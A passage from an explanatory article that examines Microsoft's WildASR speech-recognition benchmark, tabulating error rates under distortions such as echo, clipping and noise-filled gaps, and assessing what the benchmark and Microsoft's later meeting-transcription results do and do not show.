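For the first group, Tay and colleagues digitally distorted real speech from the FLEURS test set and from recorded conversations. Only the distortions are artificial, although Microsoft calls WildASR a "synthetic dataset". Real voices can be much harder to transcribe than computer-generated ones. When Tay and colleagues replaced recordings of English-speaking children with computer-generated child voices saying the same words, Whisper-large-v3's error rate fell from 21.7% to 3.7%.

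Tay and colleagues tested seven systems, including Whisper-large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and an older version of Scribe. These are the average error rates by recording condition, with characters instead of words for Japanese:

| | English, read (FLEURS) | English, conversation | Japanese, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.1% | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% | 33.7% |
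| Landline compression | 10.4% | 20.5% | 29.1% |
| Mobile compression | 5.2% | 22.9% | 33.8% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% | 52.0% |
| Noise-filled gaps | 6.7% | 87.6% | 138.7% |

The noise-filled gaps had little effect on read English but a drastic one on conversation. Each recording had three or five bursts of steady noise between fragments of speech, and each burst lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. The bursts covered no words, so they would not have affected a perfect recogniser. An error rate of 138.7% means that the systems added at least 39 characters for every 100 spoken. People who listened to samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7%.

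WildASR therefore tests whether noise makes a model invent text, but not whether the model can transcribe speech over noise. None of its recordings has café or crowd noise behind the speech, and Tay and colleagues list overlapping speakers among the conditions they left out. Of the three abilities Microsoft AI claimed in April, WildASR provides good evidence about handling low-quality recordings, partial evidence about handling background noise and none about handling overlapping speech.

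Microsoft doesn't give the error rates or name the other models, and it reports only one result for the whole benchmark. Recordings with noise-filled gaps make up about a quarter of WildASR's recordings, so a model could come first overall without being the best on them. Some of WildASR's recordings come from FLEURS, and Microsoft's models have an advantage on these because they already do well on FLEURS. WildASR is public, so developers can tune their models to it.

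#### Later results on meetings

Microsoft's December post also includes the company's first results for meetings with several speakers. MAI-Transcribe-2 added diarization in September, which made it possible to measure cpWER. Microsoft reported that version 2.5 ranked first on Chinese meetings and second on English ones, behind NVIDIA's Nemotron. It also reported that version 2.5 made 66% fewer errors than version 2 in assigning words to speakers in complex meetings.

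Microsoft didn't name the recordings or give the cpWER figures in its text. A high-ranking system can still produce a poor transcript. In the office meetings that Vispute and colleagues used, the best system had a cpWER of 25.6% before they added noise and 43.1% afterwards.
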